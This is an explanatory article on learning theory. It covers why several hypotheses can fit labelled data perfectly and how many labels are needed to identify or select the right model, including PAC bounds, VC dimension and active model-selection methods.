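# When several hypotheses fit the labels perfectly: non-uniqueness and the data needed to identify the ground truth

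## What it means for several hypotheses to fit the labels perfectly

In supervised learning, a computer program uses labelled examples to learn a rule for labelling new inputs. Each example pairs an input (such as an email) with the correct label (spam or not spam). Usually more than one rule reproduces every label in the dataset. These rules can label any other input differently, and at most one of them is the rule that produced the labels.

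Learning theory, the mathematics of how much data a learner needs, treats this largely as a problem of counting how many rules still fit after a given number of labels and how many more labels would eliminate the wrong ones. The answer depends heavily on whether the goal is to find a rule that is nearly right or the correct one.

### An example small enough to count

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the standard terms with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who tastes some papayas and tries to predict from colour and softness which others will be tasty. Strings of four bits can illustrate the same terms, and they are few enough that we can list every case.

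There are 16 such strings, from 0000 to 1111, and these are the inputs. The label is 0 or 1. The *ground truth*, meaning the rule that actually produces the labels, is that the label equals the first bit. The learner does not know this. It sees n = 10 labelled examples:

- 0000, 0001, 0011, 0100 and 0101, all with label 0
- 1000, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 1111, all with label 1

Six inputs have no label yet: 0010, 0110, 0111, 1001, 1100 and 1110.

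A *hypothesis* is a rule from inputs to labels, and the *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of hypotheses from which the learner may choose. With no restriction, H contains every Boolean function on four bits. Each of the 16 inputs can take either label, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 such functions. The *loss* of a hypothesis on the dataset is the fraction of labelled examples it gets wrong. Its *error* is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn at random from the data distribution. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the error is the number of inputs it mislabels divided by 16. The learner can compute the loss but not the error, because the error depends on the unknown ground truth.

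Most of the theory also assumes the *realizable setting*, in which the ground truth belongs to H and the labels contain no mistakes, so at least one hypothesis has zero loss. But a hypothesis with zero loss may predict new cases badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that gives each papaya already tasted its known label and calls all others not tasty. This rule has zero loss on any sample. If half of all papayas are tasty, and colour and softness vary continuously so that no two papayas match exactly, its error on new papayas is one half, however large the sample is.

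The *version space* is the set of all hypotheses in the class with zero loss on the labels so far. The term comes from Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977), which describes a method for learning rules in chemical spectroscopy by keeping every rule consistent with the data and removing any that conflict with a new example. Each new label either shrinks the version space or leaves it unchanged.

In the four-bit example, the ten labels fix a function's value on ten inputs and leave it free on the other six. The version space therefore contains 2^6 = 64 functions, all with zero loss on the ten labels. One of them is the ground truth. Six are wrong on one input, 15 on two, 20 on three, 15 on four, six on five, and one on all six.

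### The no-free-lunch argument

The learner can't guess the label of an unlabelled input, such as 0010, by majority vote among the 64 functions in the version space, because the vote always ties. The 64 functions form 32 pairs that differ only on 0010. Both functions in a pair fit all ten labels, but one outputs 1 on 0010 and the other outputs 0. The vote on 0010 is therefore 32 to 32, and the same holds for each of the other five unlabelled inputs.

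More data does not help much either. If the learner obtains the label of 0010, 32 functions remain, and they split 16 to 16 on each of the five inputs still unlabelled. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) generalizes this. With k possible labels and n possible inputs, there are k^n functions. A statistician who starts out thinking them all equally likely will, after seeing m inputs labelled, think the k^(n−m) consistent ones equally likely. In the four-bit case, the learner needs all 16 labels to narrow the functions to one.

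Non-uniqueness is the core of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features. There are eight possible bowls, and six have been tasted, which leaves four possible labellings of the other two. Whatever a learning algorithm predicts for those two bowls, it is entirely right under one labelling, half right under two, and entirely wrong under one. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, and that cross-validation (choosing the method that did best on data held back from training) therefore has no more formal justification than choosing the method that did worst.

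The fact that half of the functions output 1 means that the label is 1 with probability one half only if all the functions are equally likely to be the ground truth. This is a strong assumption, because making all 65,536 functions equally likely is the same as tossing a separate fair coin for each of the 16 labels, so the known labels don't help predict the others. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that people have classified as blue for a thousand years. If all possible sequences of sky colours are assumed to be equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green as blue tomorrow.

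Wolpert replied that the burden is on the user of an algorithm to show that the real distribution over problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert should justify the uniform distribution because he introduced it, and they see little reason to grant that learning problems come from any objective distribution at all. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, argues that the world is not uniformly random and that experience shows some hypothesis classes tend to work better than others. This is an inference from past cases to future ones, so it will not persuade anyone who shares David Hume's doubts about induction, but it does seem enough to reject the claim that all algorithms do equally well in practice.

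A weaker result survives without the premise. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for every learner, and every sample size m below half the number of possible inputs, there is a task on which the learner has error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although some function labels that task perfectly. The proof does use coin tosses, but only as a device:

1. Pick 2m inputs, make them equally likely, and label them by tossing coins.
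2. A sample of m draws covers at most half of them. On the rest the learner is right half the time, so its error averages at least 1/4 over all the labellings.
3. An average of at least 1/4 means that some particular labelling gives an expected error of at least 1/4. That labelling is the hard task.
4. Since error cannot exceed 1, an expected error of 1/4 requires an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

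Every learner fails on some task, regardless of which tasks are likely. A different learner, such as one that already favours the right function, would succeed on that same task.

### What a smaller class changes

Choosing a smaller class before looking at the labels can resolve this ambiguity. Suppose H contains only four rules, each of which sets the label equal to one of the four bits. The example 0100 with label 0 eliminates the second-bit rule, and 0011 with label 0 eliminates the third-bit and fourth-bit rules. The same ten examples now leave only the first-bit rule, which labels all six remaining inputs correctly.

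A somewhat larger class gives an intermediate result. Read each string as a binary number from 0 to 15, and let H contain the *threshold* rules, which give the label 1 to every number at or above some cut-off t. There are 17 such rules, one for each t from 0 to 16. The largest number labelled 0 is 5 (0101) and the smallest labelled 1 is 8 (1000), so only the cut-offs 6, 7 and 8 fit the labels. Cut-off 8 is the ground truth, since the numbers from 8 upwards are exactly those whose first bit is 1. These three rules differ only on 0110 and 0111. They agree on the other four unlabelled inputs, so a learner can be sure of those labels without knowing which hypothesis is true.

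The *SILICA* benchmark (2026) tests whether language models can work out the rules of an invented language from a few examples. For each puzzle, a program computes the version space of possible languages. If every language in that space gives the same answer to a question, that answer counts as correct, but if the answers differ, the correct response is to abstain. By that standard, a learner using the threshold class should answer on 0010, 1001, 1100 and 1110 and abstain on the other two inputs. A learner using the class of all Boolean functions should abstain on all six.

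However, a class of the same size can give wrong answers. Suppose we reverse each of the four single-bit rules on the six unlabelled inputs and leave it unchanged on the ten labelled ones. Exactly one of the four new rules fits the data, and it is wrong on every input the learner has not seen. Sutherland points out that, in general, such a reversal does not change a class's VC dimension, the usual measure of its complexity, so VC dimension cannot identify the classes that suit the real world. The table compares five rules on the six unlabelled inputs. All five have zero loss on the labelled ones. The memorising rule is the four-bit version of the papaya rule and gives label 0 to anything new.

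| Input | First bit (ground truth) | Cut-off 7 | Cut-off 6 | Memorising rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error | 0 | 1/16 | 2/16 | 3/16 | 6/16 |

A restriction on the class is thus a prior assumption, and it can be wrong. If the true rule were "the first bit, except that 1110 has label 0", the ten labels would be the same and the single-bit class would still contain one perfect fit, but that fit would be wrong on 1110. A perfect fit therefore does not show that the class contains the true rule. If no member of the class fits, so that the version space is empty, then either the class excludes the true rule or at least one label is wrong.

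Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this is how one should read learning theory in general. Many standard algorithms take both the data and a hypothesis class H as input, and their guarantees are relative to H. Such a guarantee has the form "if the ground truth is in H, then a certain number of labels is enough", and proving it doesn't require showing that the universe is favorable to learning. One can also express prior knowledge by preferring some perfect fits to others without excluding any.

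### Three reasons why perfect fits multiply

So far a hypothesis has been a function, a complete table of inputs and labels. A neural network stores its function indirectly, as a list of numbers called parameters. This adds a kind of non-uniqueness that isn't caused by missing data.

A small network with two hidden units, which are intermediate calculations between input and output, can compute whether two bits differ. One unit computes the first bit minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The output is their sum, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Swapping the two units along with their connections changes the order of the parameters but not the output for any input. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives the redundancy from reordering a layer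 of d hidden units as d!, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. In networks of this type, doubling the parameters going into a unit and halving those coming out also leaves the function unchanged.

No number of labels will reveal which ordering is the "true" one. This does not matter for prediction, because the different versions agree on every input. Someone who wants the parameters themselves can at best recover them up to changes of this kind. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys when that is possible. For networks with tanh units, the function the network computes determines the parameters up to reordering and changes of sign, under known conditions. Networks whose units cut off negative values, like the two above, can have further redundancies. For example, a unit that computes 0·x + 0 before the cutoff and one that computes 0·x − 1 both output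 0 for every x, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

In other cases, the hypotheses are different functions, but the sample includes no input on which they differ, as with the cut-offs 6, 7 and 8. Learning that the label of 0111 is 0 eliminates 6 and 7. More labels resolve this kind of non-uniqueness if they include inputs on which the hypotheses differ. If the learner draws inputs at random from the 16, each draw has a 1/16 chance of being 0111, so the learner may label many inputs before drawing it. The probability that two hypotheses give different labels to a random input is their *disagreement probability*, which is 1/16 for the cut-offs 7 and 8.

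The disagreement probability can also be zero. If the first two bits of every input in the example are always equal, perhaps because two sensors measure the same thing, only eight of the 16 strings occur. The first-bit rule and the second-bit rule are still different functions because they label 1000 differently, but 1000 never appears. Both rules have zero loss on every sample and zero error on the distribution, so no number of further labels from the same source would remove either from the version space. A single labelled input from another source, with different first and second bits, would distinguish them. In practice, this problem occurs when models perform equally well on all the available data but behave differently in use.

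Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish changes to a network's parameters that preserve its output on all inputs, on a particular batch of data, or only on average over a distribution. The last condition is looser than the case of the two sensors, since two functions can have the same average loss while making different mistakes. This difference disappears when both have zero error, because each then agrees with the ground truth with probability one, and so they agree with each other.

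### Nearly right, or exactly right

When more labels help, the number needed depends on the goal, and threshold rules on a continuous line show how much this number can differ between the two goals. Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with label 1 at or above an unknown cut-off t and label 0 below it. After any sample, the cut-offs that still fit the labels fill the gap between the largest input with label 0 and the smallest input with label 1.

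A short argument from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows how many labels are enough to learn a threshold approximately. Let ε be the tolerated error and δ the accepted chance of drawing a misleading sample. The argument uses two strips of probability ε, one on each side of the true cut-off. If at least one example falls in each strip, every cut-off that fits the labels lies within the strips and has error of at most ε. The chance that n examples all miss a given strip is (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn), so the chance of missing either strip is at most 2e^(−εn). This is at most δ once n reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For an error of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of a misleading sample, 369 labels are enough. The guarantee covers every threshold that fits, so the learner may pick any of them.

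After those 369 labels the gap still contains infinitely many cut-offs, and the same will be true after 369 million. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the number of labels needed, based on the smallest probability that any two hypotheses in the class disagree. With fewer labels than one divided by twice that probability, every learner has at least one possible ground truth that it fails to identify with probability at least 1/4. Two cut-offs 0.0001 apart disagree with probability 0.0001, so telling them apart reliably takes at least 5,000 random labels. On a continuous line, the probability that two cut-offs disagree can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite number of random labels is enough to identify every possible cut-off. The 16 four-bit numbers don't have this problem, because labels for 7 and 8 are enough to identify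 the threshold.

Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the distribution of future inputs. György and colleagues point out that identifying the ground truth exactly amounts to being right under every possible distribution of inputs, whereas a small error is guaranteed for only one. A learner whose cut-off is off by 0.01 mislabels one input in a hundred when inputs are spread evenly over the whole interval, but it mislabels every input if they all fall between its cut-off and the true one.

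## How many labels it takes to tell candidate models apart

Exact identification is easiest to analyse with two candidate hypotheses, one of which is the ground truth. Let D be the probability that they disagree on a random example. A single labelled example on which they disagree rules one of them out. The learner stays undecided only if the two hypotheses agree on all n of its random examples, which has probability (1 − D)^n.

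If two candidates disagree on a fraction D of inputs, the probability that n independent random labels fail to separate them is (1 − D)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when n reaches ln(0.05)/ln(1 − D), or roughly 3/D. That takes 299 labels if D is 1 per cent and 2,995 if D is 0.1 per cent. For the cut-offs 7 and 8 in the four-bit example, D is 1/16 and 47 labels are enough. A learner that guesses when the labels don't separate the candidates will be right half the time, so with D at 1 per cent it needs only 230 labels for a 95 per cent chance of picking the true one.

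A learner who tolerates a 1 per cent error does not need those 299 labels, because the wrong hypothesis has an error of only D.

### Noisy labels

Now suppose that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, where η is below one half. One mismatched label no longer rules out a hypothesis, so the learner compares the two hypotheses by their likelihoods, the probability of the observed labels under each. Examples on which the hypotheses agree contribute the same factor to both likelihoods. Each example on which they disagree multiplies the likelihood ratio by (1 − η)/η in favour of the hypothesis that matches the label. The hypothesis that matches more labels therefore has the higher likelihood, and the learner can identify it without knowing η.

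A short calculation bounds how often this test picks the wrong hypothesis:

1. Let R be the likelihood of the labels under the wrong hypothesis divided by their likelihood under the true one. The test can fail only if R is at least 1, in which case √R is at least 1 too. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average value of √R.
2. R is a product of n independent factors, one per example, so the average of √R is the average for a single example raised to the power n.
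3. With probability 1 − D the hypotheses agree on the example and its factor is 1. With probability D(1 − η) they disagree and the label is right, which gives a square root of √(η/(1 − η)). With probability Dη they disagree and the label is wrong, which gives √((1 − η)/η). The two disagreement terms add up to 2D√(η(1 − η)).
4. The probability of failure is therefore at most [1 − D(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))]^n.

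This is the noise-free formula with D replaced by D(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))). At 10 per cent noise, √(0.1 × 0.9) is 0.3, so D shrinks to 0.4D and the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 2.5. The table shows how many labels bring the bound down to 5 per cent.

| Share of wrong labels (η) | Cost relative to no noise | Labels when D = 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | 1.25 | 373 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 530 |
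| 10% | 2.5 | 748 |
| 20% | 5 | 1,497 |
| 30% | 12 | 3,587 |
| 40% | 49.5 | 14,826 |

The bound overstates the number of labels needed. At 10 per cent noise, a direct calculation shows that about 475 are enough, and the true ratio approaches 2.5 only as the required certainty increases. But no other test would need far fewer labels. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) restates a general law that the number of samples needed to tell two equally likely distributions apart is, up to a constant factor, ln(1/δ) divided by the Hellinger divergence, a measure of how far apart the distributions are. For two hypotheses with noisy labels, this divergence is exactly D(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))).

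The law needs correcting when one possibility starts out much less likely than the other, a case Pensia and colleagues solve. One of their examples compares a coin that never lands heads with one that occasionally does. Suppose the second coin lands heads 1 per cent of the time, one of the coins has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and the overall chance of error must not exceed one in ten thousand. Telling the coins apart then takes 917 tosses if the less likely coin is the one that never lands heads, and 230 if it is the other.

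Whether label errors are independent matters more than how common they are. If two hypotheses differ on 1 per cent of inputs (D = 1 per cent) and an annotator consistently mislabels half of those, the errors affect only 0.5 per cent of all examples, but they leave the evidence evenly split, and no number of further labels helps. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies tests designed to withstand a given amount of such contamination. For some pairs of distributions, a test designed for slightly too little contamination fails completely, with its two error probabilities adding up to nearly 1 as the data grow. Designing for slightly too much is safe but can greatly increase the number of samples needed.

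### A pool of candidates

Suppose there are k candidates, one of them is the ground truth, and every rival disagrees with it on at least a fraction Δ of inputs. Each rival survives n noise-free labels with probability at most (1 − Δ)^n. The probability that any rival survives is at most the sum of these probabilities (the *union bound*), which is at most (k − 1)(1 − Δ)^n and so less than (k − 1)e^(−Δn). Therefore ln((k − 1)/δ)/Δ labels are enough to keep the probability that any rival survives below δ. For 100 candidates, a Δ of 1 per cent and a δ of 5 per cent, this is about 760 labels, or about 1,900 with 10 per cent noise.

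Going from one rival to 99 multiplies the number of labels needed by only about 2.5. Each further tenfold increase in the pool adds 230 labels, so a million candidates need fewer than 1,700. Halving Δ, by contrast, doubles the number needed. The logarithmic growth with pool size also makes bounds for whole hypothesis classes possible.

The union bound is loosest when the rivals' errors overlap completely. If all 99 are wrong on the same 1 per cent of inputs, one example from that region eliminates them all, and 299 labels are enough. If each is wrong on a separate 1 per cent, the learner needs an example from each of 99 regions, which takes about 750 labels, close to the union bound. György and colleagues' lower bound is much weaker here, at 50 labels.

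### When no candidate is the ground truth

In practice, the candidates are usually trained models, and all of them make mistakes. Eliminating every model that gets a label wrong would therefore leave none, given enough labels. The usual remedy is to compare the models' error rates on a *validation set*, which consists of labelled examples held back from training.

Suppose labels are binary, model A is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs and model B is wrong on 11 per cent. The number of labels needed to find out that A is better depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If B is wrong wherever A is, they disagree on just 1 per cent of inputs and A is right on all of those, so 299 labels are enough, the same number as if A were the ground truth. If they are never wrong on the same input, they disagree on 21 per cent of inputs, and A is wrong on 10/21 of those, or about 48 per cent. This has the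 same effect as label noise at that rate, for which the noise formula gives about 12,600 labels.

If nothing is known about the overlap, Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder guarantee. It limits the probability that an average of bounded quantities falls far from its expected value. The difference between two candidates' losses on an example is −1, 0 or 1, so a candidate whose error is higher by g will do at least as well as the best one on n examples with probability at most e^(−ng²/2). With k candidates, 2 ln((k − 1)/δ)/g² labels are enough. For 100 candidates and a gap of one percentage point, that is about 152,000 labels, compared with 760 when the truth is in the pool, and most of the increase comes from dividing by the square of the gap instead of the gap itself.

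*Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* calls the gap between the best and second-best model the maximum discrimination error, and proves that selection succeeds if every estimated error is accurate to within a fraction of that gap. The gap depends on the unknown distribution, so nobody knows it in advance, and no sample size guarantees choosing the best model in every case. Choosing a model close to the best is a weaker aim that doesn't depend on the gap. The same 152,000 labels give a 95 per cent chance of choosing a model within one percentage point of the best, however small the gaps, because confusing two nearly equal models reduces accuracy only slightly.

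### Labelling only where the candidates disagree

So far the learner has labelled every input it drew, but it can compare the candidates' predictions before requesting any labels, using only computing time. If two noise-free candidates disagree on 1 per cent of inputs, the learner can search unlabelled inputs until it finds one on which they differ, after 100 on average, and label only that one. That label is enough to tell the candidates apart, whereas labelling randomly drawn inputs takes 299 labels for a 95 per cent chance of doing so.

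The same method works for k candidates if the truth is among them. The learner picks any two remaining candidates, finds an input on which they differ and gets its label. Each label eliminates at least one of the two and never the ground truth, so at most k − 1 labels are needed. The unlabelled inputs must include at least one on which each rival differs from the truth, and for 100 candidates the union bound again gives 760 as a sufficient number. The learner therefore needs at most 99 labels instead of 760. All 99 are necessary only in unlucky cases, such as when each rival is wrong on a single input that all the others get right. If the learner can always find an input that splits the remaining candidates evenly, seven labels are enough, though finding good splits requires a query strategy.

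Labelling only disputed inputs also helps when labels are noisy. D equals 1 on these inputs, so with 10 per cent noise the bound for two candidates falls from 748 labels to six. Even three labels are enough, because the chance that at least two of them are wrong is only 2.8 per cent.

If the truth is not in the pool, k − 1 labels are no longer guaranteed to be enough. However, inputs on which all candidates agree still cannot change their ranking by accuracy, so the learner can skip them. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, measured how much labelling this saves in 108 comparisons of four or eight models on nine datasets. On average, the models disagreed on about 21 per cent of the examples, and labelling only those identified the most accurate model in all 108 comparisons. The learner can often stop earlier. For example, if one of two models is ahead by 12 correct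 answers and only 11 disputed inputs remain unlabelled, the other cannot catch up.

This saving depends on judging models by accuracy. Kuboyama also compared the models by a score for classifiers that may decline to answer when unsure, which penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. Two models that make identical predictions can score differently because they are confident about different inputs. Labels on disputed inputs settled none of the 108 comparisons by this score. Even someone who already knew every label would have needed to reveal 56 to 57 per cent of them, on average, to prove which model scored higher.

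### CODA and other active methods

Labelling a fifth of a large dataset may still be too expensive. *Active model selection* aims to find the best model with far fewer labels by estimating which disputed inputs would be most informative, but the model it selects is not certain to be the best.

*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch et al., 2024) introduced ModelSelector, which uses the noise model described above. It treats the true labels as the best model's predictions, each flipped with probability ε. Each time a model gets a label right, its odds of being the best rise by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε relative to any model that gets it wrong. On 16 datasets, ModelSelector found the best model with up to 94 per cent fewer labels than the strongest competing method.

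Okanovic and colleagues found that setting ε to the best model's error rate, the natural choice, can put too much weight on each label. If that model is 90 per cent accurate, each label favours a model that gets it right over one that gets it wrong by a factor of 9. They suspect that a single parameter is too simple a description of the models. The earlier comparison of models A and B suggests a more specific reason. Model A is wrong on 10 per cent of all inputs, but it can be wrong on nearly half of the disputed ones, and only the disputed ones affect the choice. A correct answer on a disputed input can therefore be much weaker evidence than a factor of 9 implies.

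CODA, short for consensus-driven active model selection, replaces the single parameter with a fuller description of each model. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, adapted it from a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene for combining the judgements of several doctors. Each model gets a *confusion matrix*, a table giving the probability of each prediction for each true class. A model might recognize 95 per cent of deer but call a third of foxes dogs. One labelled fox then changes what CODA expects of that model on every other fox. The procedure runs as follows:

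1. CODA adds up all the models' predicted probabilities for each input and takes the most popular class as a provisional label. It uses these labels to form a first estimate of every confusion matrix, blended with a default that assumes 50 per cent accuracy on each class.
2. From the matrices and their uncertainty, it computes the probability that each model is the most accurate.
3. For every unlabelled input and every label that input might have, it works out how the probabilities would change. It then requests the label that it expects to reduce the uncertainty about the best model the most.
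4. A person supplies the label, CODA adjusts the matrices slightly, and the process repeats from step 2.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 trained models, including identifying animals in wildlife photographs, finding tumours in tissue images and classifying text. They measured regret, the difference in accuracy between the chosen model and the best one, added up over the first 100 labels. CODA had the lowest regret on 18 tasks, and they report that it needed more than 70 per cent fewer labels than the previous best method to find the best model. On more than half of the tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best. Much of this came from the first step, since the provisional labels alone matched or beat earlier label-free methods on 20 of the 26 tasks.

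The same reliance on consensus caused CODA's worst failures. On CoLA, a text classification task, its total regret was six times that of random labelling. After 50 labels it chose a model only 0.4 percentage points below the best, but by 100 labels it had switched to one that gives every input the same class and was 56 points worse. CODA had overestimated how common that class was. On CivilComments, a toxic comment detection task, its regret was 2.3 times that of random labelling. CODA initially gave too much weight to the rare class, on which the best model was only 54 per cent accurate, compared with 98 per cent on the common class.

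A larger test, *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this instability is not limited to a few unusual datasets. It compared ways of choosing among 16,977 image-classification programs, most of them written by AI agents, with at most 25 labels. Random labelling did very well, and had the lowest average regret on the pools of human-designed programs. Its results varied considerably from run to run, while CODA and ModelSelector were more consistent and often reached the best program sooner. But on one task, grading eye disease from photographs, both found the best program within 25 labels and then, after 40, switched to one whose accuracy was 30 per cent worse. This may be because agents produce many variants of the same program, so a popular answer may reflect a shared mistake.

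Lin and colleagues also asked whether labels are better used to choose a program or to train it. In one setup, they used all the labels for training and then chose a program without labels. In the other, they used half for training and half for selection. On the eye-disease images, the even split raised the chosen program's accuracy by 19 to 26 percentage points, depending on the selection method. On an object-counting task, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 29 points, with the largest loss under CODA. Using labels for selection helped mainly where the label-free choice was poor.

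Researchers have also applied active selection to language models, whose free-text answers rarely match word for word. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces Select-LLM, which measures how similar the models' answers are and requests a reference answer where the models most likely to be best differ most. On 23 datasets with 156 models, it needed between 15 and 82 per cent fewer labels than the strongest alternative to identify the best model reliably. The paper did not compare Select-LLM with CODA, so the results do not show which of the two is better.

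Durmazkeser and colleagues leave when to stop labelling to future work. A model's estimated probability of being the best is a poor guide to when to stop, given how CODA changed its choice on CoLA. Kuboyama's stopping test is valid for any labelling order, so a user comparing classifiers by accuracy could combine it with any of these methods. But it certifies a winner only when the remaining disputed inputs could not reverse the result, which may require labelling nearly all the disputed inputs if two models are closely matched.

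## How many labels make every perfect fit nearly right

The formula for a pool of candidates assumed that every rival disagrees with the ground truth on at least a fraction Δ of inputs. A large hypothesis class usually violates that assumption, because it contains rules that differ from the truth only on rare inputs. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a goal that allows such small differences. The learner's rule should have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a rule is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC.

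The strong form of this goal requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the n random examples, every hypothesis in the version space has an error of at most ε. This must hold for every input distribution and every ground truth in H. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison call a version space "ε-exhausted" when all its hypotheses meet this error bound.

### Counting a finite class

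The argument for a pool also works for a finite class H, with ε in place of Δ. A hypothesis is bad if its error is greater than ε. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them fits all n labels is at most |H|e^(−εn). This is at most δ once n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

As an example, suppose ε is 1 per cent, δ is 5 per cent and the inputs are strings of 20 bits. A *conjunction* is a rule such as "the label is 1 if bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0". It can require each bit to be 1, require it to be 0 or ignore it, so there are 3^20 conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of 3^20 is about 22, so the formula gives (22 + 3)/0.01, or about 2,500 labels. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Probably Approximately Correct Learning* first analyse one algorithm for conjunctions step by step. That analysis gives about 26,700 labels in this case, so the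 counting argument is simpler and also gives a lower number here.

Now let H contain every Boolean function on 20 bits. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs and therefore 2^1,048,576 functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 727,000, so the formula gives over 72 million labels, about 69 times the number of possible inputs.

That figure is close to the truth. Random draws repeat inputs, and a perfect fit from this class can be wrong on every input the learner hasn't seen. If all inputs are equally likely, the learner needs about 4.8 million draws before the unseen ones make up only 1 per cent. Other distributions can require more draws. If one input has 97.3 per cent of the probability and the other inputs share the rest equally, the unseen inputs still make up 1 per cent of the distribution after 38 million draws.

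The difference between 2,500 and 72 million labels comes entirely from restricting the class. Identifying one conjunction takes 32 bits, while identifying an arbitrary function takes 1,048,576 bits, one for each input. In the larger class, as with the unrestricted four-bit functions, the learner can only memorise. The Oxford notes present the finite-class bound as a version of Occam's razor, in which a rule that fits the data is likely to predict well if its description is sufficiently shorter than the data.

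The guarantee assumes that the ground truth is a conjunction and that the learner fixes the class before seeing the labels. A learner that chose the class afterwards could memorise the sample and declare a class containing only the memorised rule, making ln|H| zero.

A rule can also have a small error and still be wrong on almost every input with label 1. Suppose the true rule is that the first ten bits are all 1, and all inputs are equally likely. Only 1,024 inputs have label 1. The rule that all 20 bits are 1 gets 1,023 of them wrong, yet its error is just under 0.1 per cent, well within the tolerance. After 2,500 labels, it has about a 9 per cent chance of still being in the version space.

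A larger class is sometimes more practical than the smallest suitable one. For example, there are at most 3^60 rules on 20 bits that give label 1 when at least one of three conjunctions holds, so about 6,900 labels are enough. But finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The University of Oxford notes describe how to rewrite every such rule as a list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "at least one of these three bits has the stated value". A fast algorithm can find a fit in the larger class of all such lists, but this class contains up to 2^9,120 rules on 20 bits, so the bound rises to about 632,000 labels.

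### Counting patterns instead of rules

There are infinitely many threshold rules on a continuous line, so the counting formula gives no finite answer for them. Yet 369 labels were enough to learn a threshold to within 1 per cent, because most thresholds cannot be told apart on any given sample. A threshold can label a hundred inputs on a line in only 101 ways, one for each position of the cut-off among them.

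The *growth function* of a class is the largest number of different labellings its hypotheses can produce on n inputs, which is at most 2^n. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way. Its *VC dimension* d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Threshold rules that label inputs 1 to the right of a cutoff and 0 to the left can give a single input either label, but they can't label the left of two inputs 1 and the right one 0, so d = 1. Intervals, which label inputs 1 between two end points and 0 elsewhere, have d = 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three inputs without the middle one.

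Once n exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of patterns grows far more slowly than 2^n. The *Sauer–Shelah lemma* limits the count to the number of ways of choosing at most d of the n inputs, which is at most (en/d)^d when n is at least d. Intervals have d = 2, so on 100 inputs they can produce at most 5,051 of the roughly 10^30 conceivable patterns, and they reach that limit.

*The Combinatorial Core of Learning* (Topics in Learning Theory, 2026) proves the lemma by removing the last input. The number of patterns on n inputs equals the number on the first n − 1, plus one for each shorter pattern that can continue with either label. These two-way patterns have a VC dimension of at most d − 1, because if they shattered d inputs, adding the last input would give a shattered set of d + 1. Repeating the step gives the same recurrence as Pascal's triangle, and the limit follows.

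### The two-sample argument

It would be convenient to replace |H| with the growth function in the finite-class proof, but this doesn't work directly. A hypothesis's error depends on all inputs, whereas the growth function counts patterns on finitely many. The standard solution is to imagine a second sample that the learner never sees. Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, give the argument as follows:

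1. Suppose some hypothesis fits all n labels but has an error above ε. On a second sample of n examples, it should make more than εn mistakes on average. If n is at least 8/ε, it makes at least εn/2 with probability at least one half.
2. So the probability of a bad perfect fit is at most twice the probability that some hypothesis makes no mistakes on the first sample and at least εn/2 on the second.
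3. This second event involves only 2n inputs, on which the class has at most as many patterns as its growth function allows.
4. Now imagine drawing all 2n examples first and splitting them at random into two halves. If a pattern contains M mistakes, the chance that all of them land in the second half is at most 2^(−M), and here M is at least εn/2.
5. By the union bound, the probability of a bad perfect fit is at most 2 × (2en/d)^d × 2^(−εn/2).

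The middle factor grows as a power of n and the last factor shrinks exponentially, so the product eventually falls below any δ. Solving for n gives an upper bound of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. The ln(1/ε) appears because n has to be roughly d/ε, and the number of patterns depends on the ratio n/d.

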